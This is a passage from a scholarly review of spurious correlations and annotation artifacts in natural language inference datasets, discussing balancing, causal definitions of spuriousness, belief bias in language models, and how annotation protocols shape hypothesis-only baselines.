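Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that balancing removes some harmful correlations and can help models generalise to new data. Filtering also makes datasets smaller, which lowers the cost of training. But they object to the goal of removing every spurious correlation, which they think has led to a race between stricter filters and stronger models.

They make an exception for social biases. Texts often associate a profession with one gender or race, and a model that falls back on this association can do harm in machine translation or automated lending decisions. They see good reason to stop a model from learning such associations, although they doubt that balancing can fully prevent it.

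Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for associations between a profession and a gender, which weakens any general defence of natural regularities. Such an association is at least as common in ordinary text as many harmless defaults, and a reader could use it to fill a gap in the same way. They reject it because of its consequences, so even they do not think a regularity's presence in ordinary language is enough to justify a model's use of it.

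### Whether "cat" has a fallback meaning

Schwartz and Stanovsky mention both "cat" as a sign of contradiction and Biden as president when they explain what balancing would remove. They say that a fallback meaning can come from dataset artifacts as well as from cultural and historical contexts. The two cases differ because someone who hears "the president" has to work out who is meant, and knowing who holds the office helps. A reader doesn't have to fill in the meaning of "cat" in an SNLI hypothesis this way, and the word's usual meaning gives no reason to think that the sentence contradicts anything. To exploit the correlation, a reader would need to know that SNLI's workers were often contradicting captions about dogs.

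The sentence about "cat" may mean only that balancing removes good and bad defaults alike. If so, it is an argument against indiscriminate balancing, not a defence of every artifact. A researcher could accept it and still balance the data for "cat" but not for presidents.

Some of SNLI's other patterns, such as the link between generic words and entailment, more plausibly belong to language. "There are animals outdoors" is true of more photographs than "A spaniel is chasing a red ball", because a general statement holds in more situations than a specific one. A reader who had to bet on one of them without seeing the caption should choose the general one. The link therefore has some basis in meaning, although the workers' habit of generalising from the caption probably makes it much stronger.

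One way to test whether a regularity belongs to language is to look for it in a model trained on ordinary text but not yet on the task. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, did this for word overlap, the tendency of models to predict "entailment" when the hypothesis repeats the words of the premise. This tendency causes errors on pairs such as "The young lady is giving the old man a hug" and "The young man is giving the old man a hug."

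In one experiment, the language model BERT filled a gap between the two sentences of an NLI pair with "yes", "maybe" or "no". The test pairs came from HANS, a challenge set in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Without any NLI training, BERT was right on 57.5% of the entailed pairs and 53.1% of the others. After training on 32 examples from MultiNLI, it was right on 98.3% of the entailed pairs and 3.3% of the others.

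Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the task data, not from pretraining. The result fits that conclusion, but before training on the task the model was also poor at it, with 42% accuracy on MultiNLI, where guessing gives about a third. A model that barely connects the two sentences may be unable to show a preference that depends on comparing them. The result also concerns only one regularity and doesn't show whether BERT had already learned defaults about negation or generic words.

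### Training data and test data

Schwartz and Stanovsky say that researchers should not deal with spurious correlations in training sets by making the data more balanced, and they recommend putting more effort into large test sets. The defect view is strongest for test data, so the two positions conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. One could train a model on ordinary, unbalanced text and then test it on examples where its default assumptions do not give away the answer.

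Whether balancing the answers harms a test depends on how much context the test supplies. If every item about a gift makes the recipient's reaction clear, a competent reader can expect happiness by default and still notice evidence of disappointment, so using equal numbers of happy and disappointed recipients does not lower that reader's score. If the only information in each item is that someone received a gift, equal numbers of the two answers would make the labels arbitrary, and even the best reader would score no better than chance.

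NLI mostly avoids this problem because it has a neutral label for cases that the premise leaves open. Given "A girl is opening a birthday present", a strict reader would mark "The girl is happy" as neutral, because the default about gifts makes the hypothesis likely but not certain. Readers still use defaults to interpret the premise, for example when they assume that the two sentences describe the same scene. But a reader who treats anything probable as entailed would get the birthday example wrong, unless the dataset defines entailment by what people ordinarily conclude.

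### What ordinary readers conclude

Researchers argued about that definition long before SNLI. The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, which began in 2005, counted a hypothesis as entailed if a person reading the text would typically infer that it was most likely true. Under this rule, "The girl is happy" might well count as entailed.

Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected in 2005 that the challenge mixed different kinds of inference. They distinguished strict entailments from conventional implicatures, which come from the choice of words, and conversational implicatures, which come from the assumption that a speaker is being cooperative. "She managed to open the door" entails that she opened it and conventionally implies that this took some effort. "Some of the guests left" conversationally implies that others stayed, but it would still be true if everyone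 had left. Inferences from world knowledge were another, less clearly defined group. Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch preferred the name "textual inference" and wanted test examples that matched these patterns more directly.

In a 2006 reply, Christopher Manning defended the looser task, arguing that language technology needs it. His example was a search for evidence that using cell phones may affect male fertility. The search should find a news report that mobile phones can reduce a man's sperm count, although the two texts share only the word "phones". Making this match requires knowing how sperm count relates to fertility. *Robust Textual Inference* (Manning, 2006), the abstract of a talk from the same year, describes the task as drawing conclusions from a text "as a human would", with whatever common sense that requires.

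Manning's position supports Schwartz and Stanovsky on one important point. If the labels record what ordinary readers conclude, a model needs the same defaults as those readers to reproduce the labels. Using the distinctions that Zaenen and her colleagues draw, an evaluator could see which answers depend on the wording and which on background knowledge. But even the looser definition assumes that the person has read the text. Knowledge about sperm counts connects the news report to the search query, whereas the link between "cat" and contradiction lets a model skip the premise.

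### Belief and judgements of validity

However, when people judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises, they are influenced by whether they already believe it, an effect psychologists call belief bias. This is especially relevant to hypothesis-only baselines because anyone can judge whether a conclusion is believable without seeing the premises.

Suppose someone argues that all students read and some readers write essays, so some students must write essays. Many people accept this argument, but it is invalid because the readers who write essays might all be non-students. If "write essays" becomes "are professors", far fewer people accept the argument, although its logical form is the same. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

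In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models have the same bias. They wrote twelve groups of four syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The four syllogisms in each group were about the same three things, such as flowers, animals and reptiles, and combined valid and invalid arguments with believable and unbelievable conclusions. This roughly balanced the words between valid and invalid arguments, so a few telltale words could not explain a preference for believable conclusions. Other versions replaced the nouns with invented words, which nobody has beliefs about.

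In a revised version of the study, Dasgupta and colleagues tested five models from 2022 and 2023 and recruited 625 people in the UK. Each person answered one question from each of three tasks. For the syllogisms, the researchers told participants to assume that the premises were true and to judge only whether the conclusion followed.

*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that people and all five models judged syllogisms more accurately when the conclusion's believability matched the argument's validity (*P* ≤ 0.01 in every case). People and models tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the logic had significantly more effect on the judgments of people and three of the models. Giving one model, Chinchilla, five solved examples reduced its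 bias only slightly.

The bias was much weaker on a simple form of NLI. People and models completed sentences such as "If puddles are bigger than seas, then…", where the logically correct ending is the false statement that seas are smaller than puddles. Both groups did well, and Lampinen and colleagues found no significant effect of belief on accuracy (*P* > 0.2). The models were still less confident when the correct ending was unbelievable.

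An earlier version of the same task produced a large effect in Chinchilla, which scored above chance only when the correct ending was believable. That version did not show the model the two possible endings or give it instructions. The size of the effect therefore depends on how difficult the inference is and how the question is asked, so the syllogism results do not automatically apply to SNLI.

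The third task, the Wason selection task, asks which cards to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, and the cards show D, F, 3 and 7, the answer is D and 7. Most people choose D and 3. Another 360 people attempted the task with a 50 pence bonus for the right answer, but performance stayed low. Those who took longer than about 80 seconds did better than chance on realistic rules, such as one requiring skydivers to have a parachute, but stayed near chance on arbitrary ones.

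These experiments support Schwartz and Stanovsky's description of readers, who bring expectations to a text and use them even when told to judge only the logic. They give weaker support to the view that a competent reader *should* do so, because the effect consists partly of mistakes. Someone who accepts the argument about students and essays has reached a plausible conclusion but misjudged whether it follows from the premises. That might not matter much in a test of everyday understanding, but it is an error in a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

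Dasgupta and colleagues suggest two explanations for belief bias in models. The models may have copied mistakes that people made in the training text. Alternatively, people and models may both rely on belief because it usually helps, since most situations people reason about are familiar and most text models predict is believable. The second explanation would make belief bias a side effect of a useful habit, much as Schwartz and Stanovsky describe fallback meanings. Dasgupta and colleagues leave for future work the experiment needed to separate the two, which would change a model's training text and measure the bias again.

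## The case for judging each regularity by its causal role

Changing the director's name in a positive film review leaves the review positive, but changing "amazing" to "dreadful" may make it negative. The name and the adjective might predict the label equally well in a dataset, so label counts are not enough to distinguish them. On the causal view, a model should use the adjective and ignore the name, because only the adjective affects the correct answer. This differs from Gardner and colleagues' ban on informative words, which would apply to both the name and the adjective. It also differs from Schwartz and Stanovsky's appeal to what readers expect, since a reader may well expect a good film from a good director.

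### Pizza and "amazing"

Eisenstein illustrates the idea with the sentence "the pizza was amazing". Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews, but "pizza" does so only because these reviewers happen to like it. Other reviewers might dislike pizza, but they would be unlikely to use "amazing" as a criticism. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the review positive, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" makes it negative.

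The sentiment label therefore has counterfactual invariance with respect to the food: changing the food, with all else fixed, would not change the correct label. It has no such invariance with respect to the adjective. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property for a model's predictions instead of the label. Let *Z* be some information that should not matter, such as whether a review praises "tasty Mexican food" or "tasty Indian food", and let *X*(*z*) be the text as it would read if *Z* had the value *z*. A model *f* is counterfactually invariant to *Z* if

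$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z, z'.$$

An evaluator needs to know whether the label and the model are each invariant to a feature. If changing the feature doesn't change the correct label, the model should ignore it, and the model does ignore it if its prediction also stays the same.

### A grammar with adjustable correlations

Eisenstein compares this property with the single-word condition in a toy language. Every sentence has a food, a verb phrase such as "was" or "wasn't", and an adjective phrase. The verb and the adjective together determine the sentiment, and the food has no effect on it. A probabilistic grammar, which is a set of rewriting rules with a probability for each, generates the sentences. Its first rule picks a food and a sentiment:

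| Food | Sentiment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| pizza | positive | (1 + *α*)/4 |
| sushi | negative | (1 + *α*)/4 |
| pizza | negative | (1 − *α*)/4 |
| sushi | positive | (1 − *α*)/4 |

The parameter *α* lies between −1 and 1 and controls how strongly the food and the sentiment are correlated. Half of all sentences are about pizza, so the share of pizza sentences that are positive is (1 + *α*)/2. This share is 50% when *α* = 0 and 80% when *α* = 0.6, where a classifier given only the food would predict the sentiment correctly 80% of the time. But changing "pizza" to "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence, so a feature can predict the label without affecting it.

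Two more rules choose the verb and the adjective. A positive sentence has a plain verb and a positive adjective ("was delicious") with probability *β*<sub>+</sub>, and otherwise a negated verb and a negative adjective ("wasn't disappointing"). A negative sentence has a plain verb and a negative adjective ("was disappointing") with probability *β*<sub>−</sub>, and otherwise a negated verb and a positive adjective ("wasn't delicious"). Positive and negative sentences are equally common, which gives

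$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{positive adjective}) = \frac{\beta_+}{\beta_+ + (1-\beta_-)}, \qquad P(\text{positive} \mid \text{negated verb}) = \frac{1-\beta_+}{(1-\beta_+)+(1-\beta_-)}.$$

The adjective is uninformative only if *β*<sub>+</sub> = 1 − *β*<sub>−</sub>, and the verb only if *β*<sub>+</sub> = *β*<sub>−</sub>. A few settings show how the two conditions pull apart:

| *β*<sub>+</sub> | *β*<sub>−</sub> | Positive share, given a positive adjective | Positive share, given a negated verb |
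|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 83% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

When both parameters are 0.5, neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the sentiment. But changing "was" to "wasn't" still reverses the sentiment of every sentence, so a feature can affect the label without predicting it.

This is also the only setting that meets Gardner and colleagues' condition for every word, and it requires *α* = 0 as well. Writers would have to negate half of their verbs and use "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". The toy grammar departs from balance whenever writers negate less than half the time, which few people would call a bias, yet Gardner and colleagues attribute such departures to bias and priming in the people who write the data. A larger grammar adds more such conditions, so Eisenstein expects full balance to be extremely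 rare in real language.

Eisenstein still finds the single-word condition useful for identifying correlations that might need to be removed. The ones to remove are those where a word predicts the label even though changing the word would not change the label. In the toy language, this applies to "pizza" but not to "delicious".

The main reason to worry about these correlations is that they tend to fail on new data. Word meanings vary less between settings than how often people say things, so *α* may change sign on a website whose users prefer sushi, while "delicious" will remain a compliment. But a correlation with a causal basis can also be unstable. If *β*<sub>+</sub> and *β*<sub>−</sub> are both 0.9, a model that reads only the adjective is right 90% of the time. In text with more negation, where both are 0.6, it is right 60% of the time, even though the words mean the same things. The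 causal role of "delicious" justifies using the word but not relying on it alone, which was Gardner and colleagues' concern about "amazing".

### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate using a feature from relying on it alone, with two measures borrowed from the study of causation. The probability of necessity (PN) concerns examples that have both the feature and the label, and is the chance that changing the feature would change the label. The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns examples that have neither, and is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. Let *w* mean that the feature is present, *w̄* that something else stands in its place, and *c* the rest of the text. For a label *y*,

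$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y_{\bar w} \neq y \mid w,\ c,\ Y = y\big)$$

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y_{w} = y \mid \bar w,\ c,\ Y \neq y\big)$$

where *Y* is the example's actual label, and the subscript on *Y* marks the label it would have after someone replaced the feature (*w̄*) or added it (*w*). Both depend on the context. Changing a film's title rarely changes the sentiment of a review, but it can if the review says the film is on a similar level to *Titanic*. Joshi and colleagues therefore average each measure over contexts.

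"Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?" defines a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency. Under this definition, nearly every feature of language is somewhat spurious, since context can almost always change its effect. It is more useful to separate low-PS features by their probability of necessity (PN). A model should ignore those whose PN is also low, but it has to use high-PN features in combination with the context.

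| Feature | Label it predicts | PN | PS | What a model should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director's name | positive review | low | low | ignore it |
| "!!" added to a hypothesis | neutral | 0 | low | ignore it |
| "Not" and other negations | contradiction | 0.8 | low | combine it with the context |
| Word overlap with the premise | entailment | 0.7 | low | combine it with the context |

Joshi and colleagues added the exclamation marks to MultiNLI themselves, so that a quarter of the hypotheses ended in "!!" and 90% of those were neutral. This gave them a feature that was certainly irrelevant. For negation, they use the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" and the contradictory hypothesis "The differential will not grow". If "not" is blanked out, a reader cannot tell what the label should be.

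Their example of word overlap starts from the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor":

| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| The actor paid the doctor. | entailment |
| The teacher paid the doctor. | neutral |
| The actor liked the doctor. | neutral |
| The actor paid the guard. | neutral |
| An actor paid the doctor. | entailment |

Only the last edit preserves the label, because "an actor" means nearly the same as "the actor" here. A word picked at random to fit the gap is rarely a synonym, so most edits that reduce the overlap change the label, and PN is high. Overlap is still not sufficient for entailment, since "The doctor paid the actor" also repeats the words of the premise but does not follow from it.

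However, these edits change the hypothesis's meaning as well as its overlap with the premise. "A performer paid the physician" shares fewer words with the premise than any hypothesis in the table, but still follows from it. The label depends on who paid whom, and overlap has a high PN mainly because random replacements also change who paid whom.

The figures for PN are also rough. Joshi and colleagues had a language model replace the feature in 20 randomly chosen examples and labelled the results themselves. With so few examples, an estimate of 0.8 is compatible with a true value from about 0.6 to 0.9.

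They give no estimates of PS, which is probably well above zero for "not". If the premise describes two dogs running through a field, negating the entailed hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" produces a contradiction, while negating the neutral hypothesis about puppies chasing a stick leaves it neutral. If most examples behave like these, adding "not" turns an entailed or neutral hypothesis into a contradiction about half the time.

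### Two things called an artifact

A word can be associated with a label because the word affects the label, or because something else, such as the writer's habits, influences both. Joshi and colleagues point out that negation in NLI is associated with contradiction for both reasons. Adding "not" can turn an entailed sentence into a contradicted one, whoever writes it. Crowd workers asked to write a contradiction also tended to negate the premise, which inflated the number of negated contradictions.

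The word "artifact" therefore covers both the function of negation and its inflated frequency, which need different treatment. In the toy grammar, *β*<sub>+</sub> and *β*<sub>−</sub> control how often each sentiment goes with a negated verb, but no setting changes what "wasn't" does to a sentence. A researcher can correct the frequency of negated contradictions in NLI data and still expect a model to process "not". A model that learned to ignore the word would fail on "The differential will not grow". Joshi and colleagues found that erasing such features from a model's internal representations lowers its accuracy.

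The same reasoning applies to "cat", although at first it seems much more like "pizza". If the premise describes a dog running, "A cat is running" contradicts it, and changing "cat" to "dog" turns the contradiction into an entailment. Changing "sleeping" to "running" can do the same. Most content words in a hypothesis help determine what it claims, so few are irrelevant in the way a director's name is. The only problem with "cat" in SNLI is that it appears too often in contradictions. For words like these, the causal view leads to nearly the same remedy as the modest defect view, which is to keep the words but make the label unpredictable from the hypothesis alone.

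Researchers still disagree about negation. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) describe negation and word overlap as "logically independent of the inference relation", contrary to Joshi and colleagues' conclusion. Their system finds patterns that correlate with a label, uses a language model to remove each pattern while preserving the correct label, and measures how much a classifier's prediction changes. This tests whether a pattern affects the model, but assumes that the pattern need not affect the label.

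One of their examples has a premise about Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal that take the pagoda form. The hypothesis denies this with "neither", "nor" and "no one". The edited version says that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown", which still contradicts the premise. So the contradiction does not need those particular words, but the new sentence is just as negative as the old one.

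The two papers disagree partly because they allow different edits. Joshi and colleagues consider how randomly replacing a word would affect the label, while Ravuru and Srivastava look for a replacement that keeps the label the same. A word can therefore count as necessary under random replacement even if a careful writer could always replace it without changing the label.

### What researchers mean by "spurious"

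Few researchers who write about spurious correlations define them causally. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, which a journal published in 2026, surveyed 287 papers and found a causal definition in only 12. Far more objected to correlations for one or more of four other reasons:

| Reason for calling a correlation spurious | Papers | Share |
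|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise to new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It causes social or ethical harm | 80 | 28% |
| A human would not use it for the task | 53 | 18% |

These reasons can conflict. People do use the gender stereotypes that Schwartz and Stanovsky reject, for example, but those stereotypes cause harm. Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness depends on what a developer wants from a model and is rarely a property of the data itself. Their example is tides and moonlight, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. In statistics this correlation is spurious, but someone who wants to predict the tide could use the brightness of the night.

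Purpose therefore matters on the causal view too. Veitch and colleagues say that an analyst has to decide for each application whether a dependence is spurious, and that using a film's genre to predict its rating may be reasonable. NLI has a narrower purpose, because the label is supposed to record a relation between the meanings of two sentences. The right question is therefore whether a change of wording would alter that relation.

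Some researchers still define spurious features by correlation alone. Ravuru and Srivastava call a feature spurious if it shifts the probability of a label. This definition covers sentiment words in film reviews, but they exempt those words as "the surface realization of the gold label". Their experiments on two sets of reviews are consistent with this exemption, because none of the 13 features they could test significantly affected the classifier when the edits preserved the sentiment. But their reason for the exemption is a causal judgement, which is not part of their definition.

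### The knowledge the causal view requires

Nobody can make this judgement from the data alone. *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)* (Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf, 2025) explains that a model trained only on observed examples cannot distinguish a spurious correlation from a causal one. The central claim of Eisenstein's paper is that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. Eisenstein doubts that anyone can write a complete causal model of a language, but thinks partial ones are feasible. For example, we know that the sentiment of a film review should not depend on which actors are in the film.

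Even with this knowledge, it can be hard to say what "all else fixed" means. In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) consider rewriting an American text in British English. "Colors" should clearly become "colours", but whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on whether we think the writer's country influences the content as well as the spelling. They also warn that annotators who rewrite NLI examples without negation may find another shortcut.

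Leeb and colleagues, who class annotation artifacts as a form of confounding (the influence of a common cause), reply that a causal model does not have to be perfect to be useful. Stating the assumptions lets other researchers challenge and improve them. This answer works well for exclamation marks and directors' names, where almost any sensible model gives the same result. It helps less with word overlap, where the result depends on which edits the researcher chooses.

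### Whether the text causes the label

Eisenstein's grammar treats the text as the cause of the label, as if an annotator had read the sentence and then judged it. SNLI's workers did the reverse, starting with a label and writing a sentence to fit. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, propose that when people produce one of these first and then produce the other from it, the first is typically the cause. Their table of tasks does not include NLI, but they discuss a close parallel, the question-answering dataset SQuAD. Its annotators saw a passage and wrote questions about it, so the answer came before the question.

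By this rule, SNLI's labels cause its hypotheses. *Counterfactual Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Training Deep Networks* (2021) adopts this reading, comparing the requested label to a treatment in a medical trial and the hypothesis to the outcome. But for about a tenth of the pairs, including the whole test set, four more workers read and labelled each pair, and their votes helped decide the final label, so the text also influenced the label.

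The causal direction is also unclear for sentiment, the task in Eisenstein's example. Jin and colleagues assume that a reviewer's opinion causes the review. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, add that a reviewer may instead arrive at a rating by writing about the experience, or an outside annotator may infer the rating from the text. *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?* (2024) notes that nobody can now trace which process produced each review in established datasets such as Yelp's.

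Researchers can rarely observe the same text with one feature changed, so they look for statistical signs that a model's predictions are invariant to that feature. Veitch and colleagues prove that these signs depend on whether the label causes the text or the text causes the label. If the label causes the text, an invariant model's predictions must be independent of the irrelevant feature among examples with the same true label. If the text causes the label, and a common cause links the label to the feature, the predictions must be independent of the feature across all examples.

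The edited version of MultiNLI shows how much these conditions differ. About a third of its hypotheses are neutral, so if 90% of those with "!!" are neutral, only about 14% of the others can be. A perfect classifier would answer "neutral" at those rates, so it fails the condition for text that causes labels. It meets the condition for labels that cause text, because it treats all truly neutral examples alike. Training a model to satisfy the wrong condition could therefore penalise correct answers.

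Elicited text raises a further problem. Eisenstein suggests that when the label causes the text, we can restate invariance as whether changing the label would change the feature. But if SNLI's instructions had asked for an entailment instead of a contradiction, the worker would have been less likely to write "cat" or "nobody". The restated test would therefore count these annotation artifacts as causal.

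A better approach is to separate the reason a worker wrote a sentence from the reason its label is correct. Whatever led someone to write "A cat is running", its relation to the premise depends on what the two sentences mean, and any reader can judge how changing a word would affect that relation. PN and PS rest on such judgements, so they apply to elicited text whether the label or the sentence came first. The statistical conditions used in training, however, do depend on how the data were produced.

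### Negation and ordinary sentiment words

Many people feel that a model should learn to associate "delicious" with praise but not "wasn't" with criticism, because only the adjective expresses an opinion. Neither the single-word condition nor counterfactual invariance supports this distinction. In Eisenstein's grammar, changing either the verb or the adjective reverses the sentiment, and a researcher can make either one uninformative by adjusting *β*<sub>+</sub> and *β*<sub>−</sub>. PN and PS do not distinguish the two features either, since both measures equal 1 for each feature in this grammar.

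This is awkward because the link between negation and contradiction did much to start the debate about artifacts. Eisenstein suggests looking across many tasks and preferring models in which each feature bears directly on only a few labels. "Delicious" would keep its link to sentiment, while "not", which can reverse almost any statement, would not be tied to any one label. Eisenstein mentions this only as a possibility and does not work out how to measure it.

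## Where the regularities come from: the annotation task or the language

Experiments can test what the three views imply about where the regularities come from. If the writing task causes them, they should change when the instructions change and vanish from sentences that nobody wrote to fit a label. If language causes them, they should persist in both cases. The causal view suggests a mixture of the two. "Not" should affect meaning the same way everywhere, but the share of negated sentences that are contradictions should vary with how people collected the data.

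Many relevant studies vary the writer but keep the task the same. A pattern that persists across writers could still come from either the task or the language, so studies that vary the task are stronger evidence of where it comes from.

### The example in the instructions

Gururangan and colleagues suspected that an example shown to SNLI's workers had primed them. The example included "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick", and its contradiction had pets sitting on a couch. In a sample of 133,629 SNLI pairs, "couch" occurs 477 times, 81% of them in contradictions, which fits their suspicion. But a worker trying to contradict an outdoor photograph might well think of a couch without having seen the example.

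MultiNLI allows a rough comparison because it used different prompts. According to Gururangan and colleagues, the words most strongly associated with entailment in MultiNLI are "some", "yes", "something", "sometimes" and "various". Words about animals and the outdoors are no longer on the list, but annotators still tend to be vaguer than the premise. However, the premises changed too, and sources such as government reports rarely mention animals, so the new prompts may not be the reason those words disappeared.

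### Sentences that annotators labelled but did not write

Poliak and colleagues sorted their ten datasets into three groups: elicited, where people wrote the hypotheses; judged, where people only labelled pairs that an automatic procedure had produced; and recast, where researchers converted data from another task with little human involvement. The majority baselines range from 34% to 85%, which makes raw gains hard to compare, so the last column gives the share of the majority baseline's errors that the hypothesis-only model removed.

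| Dataset | Type | Pairs | Hypothesis only | Majority | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 69.0% | 34.3% | 53% |
| MultiNLI matched | elicited | 425,000 | 55.5% | 35.5% | 31% |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 66.6% | 60.0% | 16% |
| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 62.6% | 57.3% | 13% |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% | 0% |
| MPE | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% | 0% |
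| Add-one RTE | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% | 0% |
| SPR | recast | 150,000 | 86.6% | 65.4% | 61% |
| FN+ | recast | 150,000 | 61.1% | 57.5% | 9% |
| DPR | recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |

Poliak and colleagues saw no general trend by method of construction. The main exception to such a trend is SPR, which has the largest effect by this measure even though its hypotheses were not elicited from annotators. But SPR includes hypotheses such as "The campaign was sentient", which knowledge of the world helps to label. Without SPR, the two elicited datasets show much larger effects than the rest.

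Dataset size is a possible confound. All four datasets with no gain have 10,000 pairs or fewer, and all the larger ones show some gain, so the classifier may have had too little data to learn from.

The comparison between SNLI and MPE is the most informative, because both draw on the Flickr30k captions and use the same three labels. MPE's hypotheses are simplified versions of captions that people wrote to describe a photograph, with no label in mind. Poliak and colleagues listed frequent words associated with one label in each dataset. Every listed word in SNLI appears with its label more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% to 67% for nearly all those in MPE. SNLI's strong cues seem to come from asking people to write a sentence for a particular label, rather than from how people describe photographs in English.

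### The same request to different writers

If a few prolific workers had caused the patterns, giving a model the identity of each sentence's writer would improve its accuracy. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained BERT on both sentences of each MultiNLI example, with the annotator's identity added. Adding the identity raised accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5%, a small but statistically significant gain.

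They also held out each of the five most prolific annotators in turn, trained on everyone else's examples, and then moved 10% to 30% of the held-out annotator's examples into the training data. If the annotator's personal style had been lowering accuracy, adding a sample of it should have helped. It made little difference on MultiNLI but raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points on two question-answering datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. MultiNLI's annotators therefore seem to have few individual habits that affect a model's accuracy, and any patterns they leave must be largely shared. This fits Gardner and colleagues' warning that hiring more people does not cancel a shared bias.

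Hypotheses written by medical experts also show these patterns. For the MedNLI dataset, described in *Lessons from Natural Language Inference in the Clinical Domain*, Romanov and Shivade (2018) had physicians follow the SNLI procedure, with premises from the medical histories of intensive-care patients. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained fastText on the hypotheses alone and scored 62.6%, where chance is 33.3%. MedNLI's training set has only 11,232 pairs, about as many as SICK or MPE have in total, so small size alone is a poor explanation for the zeros in the table above.

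Herlihy and Rudinger then looked for pairs that fit three writing strategies, using a standard vocabulary of medical terms to find them:

| Strategy | Example | Most common label | Share of matching pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a broader category | an antibiotic, for clindamycin | entailment | 45.2% |
| Suggest a plausible cause | a drug overdose, for an altered mental state | neutral | 57.8% |
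| Deny the problem or report good health | a normal heart rhythm | contradiction | 83.8% |

All three shares are significantly above one third. The strategies resemble those in SNLI, where workers replaced "dog" with "animal", added a purpose, or wrote that people were asleep. Herlihy and Rudinger conclude that people in different fields use the same abstract patterns to invent inference examples, and that the prompts may reinforce these patterns.

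This rules out careless crowd workers and photographs as the source of the artifacts. It doesn't show whether they come from the task or the language, because the physicians did the same task in the same language. The third strategy also has some basis in fact. Intensive-care patients are seriously ill, so a reader who knew where the notes came from would have some reason to doubt a report of good health before seeing the premise. But that reason comes from how Romanov and Shivade chose their premises, not from English.

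### Changing the writing task

In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) changed the annotation task while keeping the language and the source of the text fixed. Nineteen professional annotators wrote hypotheses for premises from Wikipedia using five procedures, with about ten people working on each. Each procedure produced 8,500 training examples. The researchers then trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone.

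| Procedure | Hypothesis-only score on the same kind of data | Hypothesis-only score on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Write in empty boxes, as for MultiNLI | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Write in empty boxes, with a paragraph as premise | 48.3% | 47.0% |
| Edit a similar sentence from Wikipedia | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Edit a copy of the premise | 40.4% | 39.4% |

The fifth procedure collected only entailments and contradictions. It scored 56.9%, compared with 62.4% for a two-label MultiNLI sample of about the same size.

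The classifier beat chance by about 25 points when annotators wrote in empty boxes, but by only seven when they edited a copy of the premise. Inconsistent labels can't explain the difference, because the accuracy of a model that saw both sentences fell only from 84.8% to 82.9%. The link between negation and contradiction also weakened. With empty boxes, "never" occurred 255 times, 231 of them in contradictions. With edited premises, the four words most closely tied to a label included no ordinary negation word. Someone who starts from a complete sentence can contradict it by changing a detail, as when one annotator changed "promote" to "demote" in a sentence about the rights of deaf people.

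This is the best evidence that the task causes most of the hypothesis-only signal. Its one weakness is that the procedures ran one after another with many of the same annotators. The researchers regularly gave feedback that discouraged systematic patterns, so annotators had received more of it by the later procedures.

Some of the signal remained. A classifier trained on the edited Wikipedia sentences scored 50.7% on MultiNLI and 45.1% on the kind of data it was trained on. The weak associations it had learned must have the same direction as the stronger ones in MultiNLI. They could come from language, or from these annotators still writing to fit a label.

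The cleaner data was also worse for training. Models trained on the ordinary data before learning eight other language tasks averaged 72.2 on those tasks, while models trained first on one of the four alternatives averaged between 69.2 and 70.3. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues suggest that the alternatives may still be useful for test data.

In *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020) built three datasets for which workers only labeled sentence pairs instead of writing hypotheses. For two of them, a program paired similar sentences from news reports or from Wikipedia. For the third, it paired an English Wikipedia sentence with a machine translation of its counterpart in another language. For comparison, other workers wrote hypotheses, as in MultiNLI.

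| Dataset | How the pairs arose | Hypothesis only | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | workers wrote hypotheses | 47.8% | 38.1% |
| Wikipedia | workers wrote hypotheses | 32.1% | 35.5% |
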